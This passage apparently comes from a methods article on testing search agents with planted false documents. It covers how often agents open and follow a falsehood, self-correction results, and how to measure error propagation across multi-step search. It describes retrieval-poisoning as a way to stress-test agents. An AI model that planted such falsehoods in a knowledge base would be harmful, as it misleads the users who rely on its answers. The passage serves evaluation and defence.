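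The false documents in that study didn't have to agree with one another, so an agent could search again and see which answer recurred. In a real knowledge base, another search may return the same false page, so the agent has less chance to notice the error. The study also shows why the closed-book condition is necessary. GPT-5 mini answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly when every document was false, and separate closed-book runs confirmed that models already knew many of the answers.

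Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, repeated a model's own wrong closed-book answer back to it in some runs and then let it search. Even when they put a page containing the right answer at the top of the first results, two agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36–46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage, rather than a neutral one, directly into the model's input raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron.

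Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron searched until it reached its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. It gave a readable answer in 26 runs and was right in 21 of them. Counting only those 26 runs would put its accuracy at 81%, about twice the 41% it achieved across all 51.

For each planted falsehood, a tester should therefore record whether the search returned it, whether the agent opened it, whether the next query relied on it, and what the final answer was. Suppose an agent opens the page with the wrong architect in 80% of runs, searches for that person in 75% of those, and fails to recover in 90% of the runs where it does both. The falsehood then determines the final answer in 54% of all runs. A low figure may also mean that the agent never reached the falsehood. According to *DeFT-RAG* (2026), methods that search step by step found all the necessary evidence for only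 19–41% of three-step questions.

None of these experiments compared falsehoods planted at early steps with those planted at late steps. Ning and Li describe it as an open problem to measure how a change in the documents spreads through a multi-step search. An agent that writes its own queries needs its own pilot study, with its searches allowed to vary, because the within-question variance may be much larger.
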